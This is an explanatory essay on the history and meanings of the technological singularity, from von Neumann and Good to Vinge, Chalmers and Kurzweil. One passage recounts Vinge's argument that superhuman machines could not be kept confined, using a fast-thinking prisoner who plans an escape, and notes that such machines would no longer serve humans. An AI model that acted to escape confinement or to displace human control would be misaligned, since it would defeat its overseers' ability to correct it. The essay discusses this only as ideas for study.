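# Near-term predictions of the technological singularity and Vinge's original concept

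## What the word "singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology creates minds more intelligent than humans, those minds take over from humans in driving progress, and human models of the future fail. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized this meaning in a 1993 essay. Others, before and since, have used the word more loosely or for different things, such as the general acceleration of technology or a merger of humans with computers.

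The term's looseness began to matter in 2026, when several leaders of AI companies said that the singularity had started. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and a more guarded one by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who spoke of its "foothills". The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had crossed over on January 1, but admitted in the same letter that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined what they meant. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, a merger with machines, and a future that nobody can foresee, and judged that the world of 2026 met none of them.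 These definitions also describe different events, so a person could believe in one and reject the rest.

### The mathematical and physical senses

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well-behaved. A simple example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks toward zero and is undefined at zero.

A quantity that grows over time can also reach infinity by a particular date, but not through ordinary exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any date. To reach infinity, the doublings have to speed up. If the first takes 32 years, the next 16, the next 8 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into 64 years.

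Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois built a famous example in 1960. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts, they fitted an equation to 24 estimates of the world's population over about 2,000 years. Slightly simplified, it is

N = K / (T − t)

where N is the number of people, t is the current date in years, T is a fixed date in the future and K is a constant of about 179 billion. Under this equation each doubling takes half of the time that remains before T. The best fit put T in November 2026, give or take five and a half years. One year before T the formula gives 179 billion people, and at T it requires a division by zero.

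The actual figure when the date came round was a little over eight billion, because growth had dropped below the curve from about 1993. Von Foerster would not have been shocked. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really believe in the infinity and used the equation to make a point. (An account in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) describes his curve as exponential, which is a common slip. An exponential curve would never have given him a date.)

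A singularity in an equation is usually a sign that the equation no longer describes its subject. Most physicists read the singularities of general relativity this way. The theory gives infinite density at the centre of a black hole, and they take this to mean that the theory breaks down there.

Around that centre is the event horizon, a boundary that light and everything else cannot escape from behind, so an outside observer cannot see past it. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the horizon to explain why people might not notice a technological singularity as it happened. Someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon and loses contact with the rest of the universe for good, yet everything still looks the same to them. Writers on technology use the word "singularity", but they often have the event horizon in mind.

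### Von Neumann's remark

Later writers cite an obituary of John von Neumann as the earliest use of the word "singularity" about human history. Von Neumann, who founded game theory and did much of the early work on electronic computing, died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote the obituary for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it could not continue.

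That sentence is the whole record, and it concerns the pace of technology in general. It contains nothing about minds greater than human ones, though Ulam describes elsewhere in the memoir how von Neumann had turned to computing machines and the workings of the nervous system.

It is uncertain whether the word "singularity" was von Neumann's or Ulam's. Ulam paraphrased the conversation without quotation marks, although in the sentence just before it he quoted von Neumann directly on the chance that humanity might lose its interest in science. The same unquoted sentence appears in the draft, Ulam (1957), which he sent at the end of December to Robert Oppenheimer, who replied that he "would not change a word". "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of tending steadily to infinity. Both men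 knew the term well, but we cannot tell from one sentence whether either of them meant it technically or whether "essential" was only there for emphasis.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and credited the word to von Neumann, but he thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", Vinge wrote, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches.

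Journalists tend to overlook this distinction. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* credits von Neumann with first conceiving of a point beyond which people can't predict or control technology, although Ulam's sentence doesn't mention prediction or control.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument about machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began from the claim that the survival of mankind depends on building such a machine early. The central argument takes only a few lines:

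1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. The better machines could do the same in their turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted the whole sentence, but others sometimes omit the proviso, as organism.earth does in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, its collection of lines from the paper.

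By definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines. It does not follow that it could design a machine better than itself, or that each generation would gain as much as the one before. If each gain were half the previous one, the total would stay below twice the first gain. The definition also does not establish that anyone will ever build such a machine. Good treated that as a separate matter of judgment, and thought it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to speculate about its successors because ultraintelligent machines would design them all, and he felt in no position to guess what principles those machines would devise.

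Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", not a singularity, but later writers have merged the two. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam writes that Good described "singularity in 1965". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* merges them in its title, though its text says more carefully that the concept got the name later. Vinge contributed to this by placing Ulam's sentence and Good's passage almost side by side. Some researchers have preferred to keep the terms separate. Before discussing the arguments for and against an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser (2012) explained what he was not claiming, because "singularity" had become attached to several ideas that he did not want to defend.

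Writers on AI now have separate names for the stages of Good's story:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, although definitions vary from one speaker to the next.
- **Superhuman intelligence**, which most recent authors call superintelligence, is intelligence greater than that of any human.
- **Recursive self-improvement** is the process in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn.
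- **Takeoff** is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and people call it fast or slow according to how long it takes.

*Superintelligence FAQ* imagines a slow takeoff in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the level of an average person. Good's argument alone does not rule this out. It implies that machines would become more intelligent, but not how quickly, and a machine might need a decade to design its successor. AGI could arrive without any takeoff, which is why Shivam calls it a milestone that could precede the singularity rather than the same event.

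### Three claims under one name

By 2007 people were using the word in so many ways that it irritated those who cared about its meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the discussion into three schools and gave a modest "core" claim and a bolder "strong" claim for each.

The first school, accelerating change, holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the future will bring more change than people expect from what they have seen in their own lifetimes. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict when a given technology, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky named the futurist Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

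He called the second school the event horizon and put Vinge in it. This school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be different in kind, beyond just having better gadgets. Its strong claim is that humans can't predict that future. Predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would require playing chess at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody of human intelligence can predict anything about a world that superhuman minds direct.

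Yudkowsky's remaining school is the intelligence explosion, which was Good's idea. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises rapidly until it reaches physical limits.

As Yudkowsky pointed out, the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what the second school says nobody can predict. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after the minds behind it have changed, which the explosion school denies. A confident forecast of an explosion conflicts with the second school too, because it predicts what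 superhuman minds will do.

Three invented worlds show that any one of the claims could be true alone.

Suppose that through the 2040s batteries, chips and gene sequencing all get cheaper at an increasing rate. Human engineers do the design work with ordinary software, and analysts predict next year's prices to within a few per cent. Change is accelerating, but no mind is more intelligent than a human's, and the future is, if anything, easy to predict.

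In a hypothetical world, a clinic gives two hundred children an intelligence far beyond that of any genius in history. Nobody can make the treatment work again, and the children cannot improve on it, so no cycle of self-improvement begins. They grow up and go into politics. Inventions arrive at the same pace as before, yet no ordinary person can predict what the world's laws and treaties will look like in thirty years.

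An intelligence explosion could, in principle, occur without accelerating technological progress or an unpredictable future. In one hypothetical case, an AI system redesigns itself through forty generations in a month and far exceeds human intelligence before reaching the limits of its hardware. Its builders have restricted it to weather forecasting, so anyone can predict what it will be doing next year, and industry continues at the steady pace of the previous century. This scenario is logically consistent, but it assumes a lot about the builders' ability to restrict the system, and Vinge would not have accepted that assumption.

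The division also clears up some of the confusion of 2026, when three outlets covered the same remarks by Musk and Altman but defined the singularity differently. Kahn describes it as a turning point at which AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up, which is closest to accelerating change. The Week describes the point at which people cannot keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, which is closer to an intelligence explosion. Live Science describes a threshold beyond which humans cannot predict the technology's advance. Each meaning requires different evidence. A count of new products bears on the first, and AI systems that design their own successors bear on the second. The third needs a record of forecasts that failed because the technology's advance had become unpredictable.

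Yudkowsky was not neutral, since he listed himself among the advocates of the intelligence explosion. He also wrote that Vinge coined the word, but Ulam had used it in print in 1958, and Vinge supplied the meaning. Vinge fits less neatly into one school than the scheme suggests, because he held some form of all three claims, linked by superhuman intelligence. In his essay, he starts from accelerating technology, argues that superhuman minds would create still more intelligent ones, and concludes that human models would fail as a result.

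Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction for most of his life. *True Names* (1981) was among the first stories set in what readers would soon call cyberspace. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) won a Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes, in the year his essay appeared. He died in March 2024, aged 79, within the period in which he had expected superhuman intelligence to arrive. He had said he would be surprised only if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

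## Vinge's argument, premise by premise

### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual conference of what is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He followed this with a column of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the column's main passage, in which Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His evidence came mostly from his own field, science fiction. He thought its writers could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

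He then built the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and its related stories around the problem. The characters spend part of history inside "bobbles", devices that isolate them from time, and come out to find the Earth empty. According to Stewart Brand's 1999 book chapter *The Singularity*, they piece together that inventions that used to take years had begun to take months and then days, and that the record then stops. They call the event the Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down and the new models are beyond their intelligence. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge told his readers to expect a real Singularity in their lifetimes.

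NASA later asked him for a talk on the subject, and he gave it in March 1993 at a symposium called VISION-21. The paper he wrote for it is the essay that later writers cite. Vinge didn't number his premises, but they come to this:

1. Technology can create minds more intelligent than humans, and it has four possible routes to them.
2. Computer hardware is improving steadily enough to make this happen within thirty years.
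3. Once a machine equals a human, machines that surpass humans will follow shortly.
4. Greater intelligence speeds up progress, and that progress includes the creation of still greater intelligence.
5. Human models of the world then fail, and the human era ends.

### Four routes

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. The one most people think of is a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might also wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. In a 2008 article for *The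 Singularity*, a special report by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he added a scenario called "Digital Gaia", in which the small networked processors inside everyday objects together form a superhuman being.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each of the original four had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. But the routes are not independent. Vinge wrote that all of them except biology depend in large part on better hardware. In comments added in 2003 and included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he conceded that biology depends on it too, though indirectly. A stall in hardware would therefore hurt all four at once, so the chance that at least one would work is lower than 76 per cent.

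The best-known objections to the AI route come from John Searle and Roger Penrose. Searle, a philosopher, asked readers in 1980 to imagine a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. He follows the rules so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand what the symbols mean. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand the symbols it processes either. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued in 1989 that human thought involves something no computation can reproduce, and he looked for the explanation in a quantum theory of gravity, which physicists have not yet found.

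Vinge did not refute either man's arguments, which he called "widely respected". He reported instead that participants in a 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist in nonbiological systems. The participants were hardly neutral, since a computer company, Thinking Machines Corporation, hosted the workshop under the title "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks".

A better reply to Searle is that his argument is about understanding, while Vinge's later premises need only performance. If the man in the room could design better computers than anyone outside it, progress would speed up whether or not he understood his own work. A better reply to Penrose comes from the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who wrote in IEEE Spectrum that no compelling evidence shows brains using the special features of quantum mechanics, and that nervous tissue is poorly suited to preserving the delicate states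 involved. Neither Searle's nor Penrose's objection much weakens the biological route or the interface route, since both routes start from a brain that already thinks.

Vinge was less clear about what would count as the singularity arriving. He believed that in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get the top score on any written intelligence test. By that standard the singularity would already have happened, so he obviously meant something more, but he gave no way to measure it. In 2008 he accepted that if humanity and its networks became the superhuman being, people might still argue afterwards about whether anything had happened.

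### Hardware and the years 2005 to 2030

Vinge based his dates largely on the trend in computer hardware. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's raw computing power and compared it with the rate at which computers were improving. Most participants at the 1992 workshop accepted his estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 fits just inside that range, though he didn't say he had derived it this way.

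The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years. If people keep repeating a prediction that something will happen "within thirty years," the deadline keeps moving. Vinge said he named specific years to avoid this ambiguity: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The "event" in that sentence is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and the upheaval comes afterwards. Vinge later blurred this distinction when he recalled the forecast as being about the singularity itself. He attached no probability to the forecast, and people can be surprised by something they had thought possible. In the essay's abstract, he predicts more boldly that the technological means will exist within thirty years, which would have been by 2023, and that the human era will end shortly after that.

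Vinge kept to his predicted window for as long as he wrote about it. In 2003 he still found it reasonable, and in 2008 he stood by 2030, barring a catastrophe. In notes for a talk to an AI conference, Vinge (2010) reported that his friends had started asking whether the singularity was on schedule, and that he told them it was.

A minority at the workshop thought that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Another minority put the gap at no more than three. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings and closes between 2007 and 2012. A ten-billionfold gap takes about 33 doublings and closes between about 2042 and 2058, well outside Vinge's window. Vinge thought that if the neuron objection were correct, there might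 never be a singularity, because the hardware trend would end before computers matched the brain.

The objection is still made. A common calculation, which the science writer John Horgan gave in IEEE Spectrum, multiplies a quadrillion synapses by ten signals a second through each to get ten quadrillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that rate in 2011. In the same article, the neurobiologist Steven Rose replied that the brain also computes through hormones, genes and other processes above and below the level of the neuron, so its real power may be many orders of magnitude greater. It is fair to answer that a machine only has to match what the brain achieves, without copying every process inside it. But then the brain's operation count, which Vinge relied on, is a poor guide to when machines will match it.

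#### Software

By 2003 Vinge thought that his essay had missed the strongest argument against him. We might build hardware as powerful as the brain and still fail to organize the parts into a superhuman mind. He summed up the danger in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals.) In symbols, it is

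E = k log H

where E is the greatest effectiveness that a software system can have, H is the power of the hardware underneath and k is a constant. Each doubling of H adds the same fixed amount to E. If hardware doubles every two years, it grows exponentially while software only climbs in a straight line, and a thousandfold improvement in chips achieves no more than the thousandfold improvement before it.

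Vinge had no proof that software would escape this law, but he did have an idea of how it might. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computing professionals that neural nets and other biological models might replace conventional engineering for the largest projects, and that programming could become an exercise in training or teaching. He had already named progress with such models and the fate of large software projects as the two trends most worth watching. He was right to single out these models, since developers now train their leading AI systems instead of writing the rules by hand.

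Vinge conceded more on the use of trends. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) objected to following exponential growth to its "logical conclusion". Vinge replied in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum that anyone who uses trends for outright forecasting invites embarrassment, though a trend can still show that something is possible. He had likewise advised the audience at his 2005 talk not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated". But his 1993 estimate of thirty years came largely from a trend. By his later standard, the hardware curve supports the claim that a singularity could happen, but gives much weaker support to any particular year.

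### From human level to something greater

The 1993 essay offers very little argument for the third premise. Vinge remarked in parentheses that if people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, there is "little doubt" that they can build a more intelligent one soon after. Fifteen years later he was still sure of this. He said that computers would probably be as smart as humans one day, but only briefly.

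He gave a better reason elsewhere in the essay, while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a machine that thinks like a human but faster. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. Such a prisoner could spend ten years planning an escape in a little over five minutes of the guards' time. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of thought.

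"Strong superhumanity" would differ in kind from human intelligence. Vinge admitted that he couldn't say exactly what it would be like, but he illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog whose mind ran fast enough to live through a thousand years would gain any human insight. Presumably it would not, because it would only have more of the same kinds of thought. Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak version, and that the strong version was the better guide to life after the singularity. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

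Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind also creates a problem for his own argument. Faster hardware turns a human-equivalent mind into a weakly superhuman one, but the claim that humans will find the future incomprehensible seems to require strong superhumanity. A very fast human-like mind might do centuries of engineering in an afternoon, and people could still follow its reports, if slowly. Vinge added that a dog mind might be different if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. A dog couldn't do that rewiring, but a fast human-like mind could study how minds work and build a different sort, so weak superhumanity might lead to strong superhumanity, but only if the fourth premise holds.

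The roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed in IEEE Spectrum that humans are machines and that engineers could in principle build their equal, but he disputed the word "shortly". He thought machines would become more intelligent with each generation while humans put the same technology into their own bodies. He called the singularity "a period, not an event" and strongly suspected that true artificial intelligence would not come before 2030.

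### The runaway

Vinge supported the claim that greater intelligence speeds up progress with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection allows, and natural selection has to test every variation in the real world. Humans can simulate "what if" scenarios in their heads and discard bad ideas before acting on them, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from other animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would likely arrive in the next century.

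The analogy supports half of the premise. Humans sped up problem-solving enormously, but for thousands of years they used that advantage to improve their tools, laws and crops, not their brains. Vinge's claim that progress would also create "still more intelligent entities" therefore needs separate support, and he said only that there seems to be no reason why it wouldn't. Critics have since proposed reasons. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company that made the Palm Pilot, told IEEE Spectrum that exponential growth consumes resources exponentially and always meets limits. He added that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which a bigger brain or a better algorithm can't replace. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the case for rapid self-improvement depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

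In 1993 Vinge expected the singularity to unfold faster than any earlier technical revolution, and spoke of what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. His 2003 comments distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one that takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In his September 2005 talk for Accelerating Change 2005, he shortened the hard takeoff to perhaps less than 100 hours. In 2008 he described an experiment that finally succeeds and transforms the world in a matter of hours.

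Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* says that Vinge thought a hard takeoff probable, although in the lines it quotes he writes only of its "possibility". He gave as grounds the Slammer worm, malicious code that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and the rise of humans among the animals. Neither supports a transformation within hours, because Slammer copied itself quickly but invented nothing, and early humans needed many thousands of years to overrun the planet.

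#### Chalmers's reconstruction

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into a form in which readers could inspect each step. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, started from Good's version, and he uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion. He defined three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

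1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Every line carries the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

Stated this way, the argument has separate steps, and each could fail on its own. Someone might accept that engineers can build machines that match the average person and then surpass the best one, but still doubt that machines would then quickly become as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Vinge's strong superhumanity belongs to this last step.

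The qualification also makes explicit that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, such as natural disasters or a lack of motivation to build it. Vinge had mostly kept this dependence in the background, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed it out in a reply. The logic of the argument can't establish how likely defeaters are.

Chalmers also removed the dates. For him, "before long" could mean centuries and "soon after" could mean decades. Prinz concluded that AI++ might be likely and still not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now living. So a person can accept every step of Chalmers's argument and still think Vinge's window absurd, because the window depended on the hardware trend rather than the argument's logic.

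Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. He complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The definitions above meet part of that complaint, but they still rely on the assumption that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, with a mouse, a genius and a machine at different points.

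### Where human models fail

Chalmers concludes that very great intelligence will exist. Vinge went further and considered how this would affect human understanding. In a 2001 interview he said that after human-equivalent machines arrived "the creative impetus would not be from us", so what followed would be in some sense unknowable. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) compared people trying to imagine those events to a flatworm trying to imagine opera.

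Vinge wasn't consistent about how much could be known about the world after the singularity. According to Elon University, which keeps a collection of early predictions about the internet, he told *Wired* in 1995 that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond it. Ten years later he made a much milder claim, that what came after would be "intrinsically less knowable" than earlier advances. He also predicted a fair amount about that world, including the merging of minds and unpleasant jobs for creatures of about human intelligence.

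The human era would end because humans would no longer be in charge. Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits or chimpanzees. He didn't believe that confining the machines would work. He also didn't believe that governments could prevent them from being built, since whoever makes each advance first gains an advantage.

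This doesn't commit him to predicting human extinction, though he thought it possible. In 2007 he said he was not convinced the machines would exterminate people, and they would be wise to keep us as a backup that can function without massive connectivity. According to the summary in the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge answered "About four hours" when Brand asked how long machines would be smart enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

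### Does the machine have to be conscious?

Vinge's language suggests that the singularity involves conscious machines. He wrote of computers that are "awake" and networks that "wake up", and he imagined a researcher protesting that all the previous models were "catatonic". Glenn Zorpette, who introduced the special report in IEEE Spectrum, considered the idea of a conscious machine central to every version of the singularity.

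The argument does not depend on consciousness, however. It requires a mind that is better than humans at solving problems and creating other minds, and none of the five premises would change if that mind had no experiences. Vinge left waking out of his 2007 definition, which refers to creatures that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". The next year he wrote that, as science explained one feature of the mind after another, people might end up with nothing but devices smarter than they are, and he was content to call that the singularity.

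In 1993, Vinge probably expected machine consciousness and runaway growth in intelligence to come together. When he described a world without a singularity, he wrote that nothing would ever "wake up" and that there would be no runaway, as if one implied the other. But believing that machines can never be conscious is not, by itself, a reason to reject his forecast.

### The essence and the glut

Vinge's remark that without superhumanity there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed" refers to Gunther Stent's 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Stent predicted that progress would end and a comfortable life would follow. He also said that one development, the creation of transhuman intelligence, would be enough to upset his prediction.

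As long as humans do all the thinking, human minds limit how many inventions and how much data can be absorbed, and producing more just adds to the backlog. A laboratory that collects data twice as fast with the same number of scientists falls further behind. In his 2007 notes Vinge cited a saying he called Edelson's Law, that the number of important insights people are *not* making grows exponentially with time. He thought only a greater mind could clear the backlog, so he wouldn't have counted a flood of new products as a singularity, however impressive they were. The Long Now Foundation's *The Singularity* (2004) summarizes a talk in which the novelist Bruce Sterling joked that a glut of unabsorbed technical riches sounded like a great description of the present.

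Vinge described the essence of the singularity in two ways. He first called it superhumanity, and a few pages later he wrote of "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". A single superhuman mind that could not improve on itself would fit the first description but not the second. Vinge expected superhuman minds to start a runaway and apparently saw no need to choose between the two. A later forecast that predicts only one of them shares only part of his concept.

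### Signs that no singularity is coming

Vinge also described what we would see if the singularity never happened. In the 1993 version, hardware performance begins to level off in the early 2000s because engineers can't automate the increasingly complex work of designing new chips. They have some very powerful machines, with superb signal processing, but can't improve them further, and no machine ever "wakes up." He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

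The 2007 talk has a fuller account, which he named the "Age of Failed Dreams". This time the trouble starts with software:

1. Writing software remains a job for software engineers, and large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it.
2. Since nobody can make good use of more powerful hardware, demand for it falls.
3. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails even though physics would allow further improvement.
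4. Basic research on materials stagnates too, partly for want of new generations of computers to support it.

In Vinge's scenario, data storage and other simple, regular kinds of hardware keep improving longest. The world ends up with excellent entertainment and enormous databases that no software can properly exploit. Vinge imagined nerds in old-folks homes in 2040 wandering around asking where the singularity was.

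These signs are useful because they could have appeared, and some seemed close at the time. The Long Now Foundation's summary mentions failed software projects at the FBI, the tax authorities and air traffic control. But the signs cover only one kind of failure. A war or another disaster could prevent a singularity even if software was doing well, and Vinge always made an exception for this. He called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" in 2005, and in 2007 he described it as the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the near future. His forecast was conditional from at least then on, so a nuclear war in 2029 would not have shown that he was wrong about machines.

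### Five questions for later predictions

Later forecasters have used Vinge's word for events that resemble his to very different degrees. The following questions help to compare them with his concept:

- What causes the change? Vinge requires minds more intelligent than humans, by whichever route they come. Faster progress under human direction is not enough.
- Is there a runaway? He expected each superhuman mind to help create greater ones, in less time than the step before.
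- How fast does it go? He leaned towards something very sudden, but he allowed for a transition of decades or longer, so speed is an expectation of his and no part of the definition.
- Can people foresee what follows? He thought that their models would fail, and that the failure would come from the gap in intelligence and not just from the amount of change.
- Do humans remain the ones who drive events? In his account they do not, even if they survive and live well.

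## Kurzweil's forecast: accelerating technology and merger with machines

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who worked on early speech and text recognition, expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045. Vinge had predicted only one event, within a range of years. Kurzweil uses "singularity" in his own sense, which he has changed over the years while keeping the same date.

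### What happens in 2029 and in 2045

Kurzweil first predicted in 1999 that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning it could communicate by text so well that nobody could tell it from a human. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) describes the bet's rules as much harder than the usual ones. He thinks that to pass, a machine would have to hide some of its ability, because solving every mathematics problem instantly would show that it was not human. He expects AI to be far better than the best humans in most fields by then. When Science Friday asked him in 2024 whether the date still stood, he said an AI would probably pass sooner, but he saw no reason to change his prediction.

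Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. In a set of questions and answers from the same year, *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) called human-level AI, and even tiny robots throughout our bodies and brains, "just the precursor". Machine intelligence would then redesign itself in ever shorter cycles, until unenhanced people could no longer follow technical progress. He put that point in 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

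By 2024 Kurzweil had come to define the singularity as the merger of humans and machines, in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power they were born with. He expects this to start in the 2030s, when computers connect to the upper levels of the neocortex, the part of the brain that does most abstract thinking. At first the artificial part of a person's mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 the extension would be "many millions-fold", or a billionfold by the figure he gave in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*.

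Vinge forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. By that standard, Kurzweil's singularity arrives in about 2029, just inside Vinge's window, so the two men nearly agree on the timing. Kurzweil expects a later stage in 2045.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As set out by Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, it goes roughly like this:

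1. Evolution uses the best methods of one stage to create the next. Technology evolves in the same way, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's.
2. Each stage therefore takes less time than the one before, and the power and cost-effectiveness of the results grow exponentially.
3. Success attracts money. As computing gets cheaper people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself goes up.
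4. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits.
5. A new method then takes over and the growth continues. Kurzweil calls this a paradigm shift.

He also wrote the law as a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the total spending on computing. With a and b as constants, the model is

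V = aW

dW/dt = bNV

The second line gives the speed at which knowledge grows. If spending stays level, that speed is proportional to existing knowledge, so knowledge grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the percentage growth rate also rises exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. Because of an algebra error, his final formula simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but his assumptions do lead to double exponential growth. The model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know.

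As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

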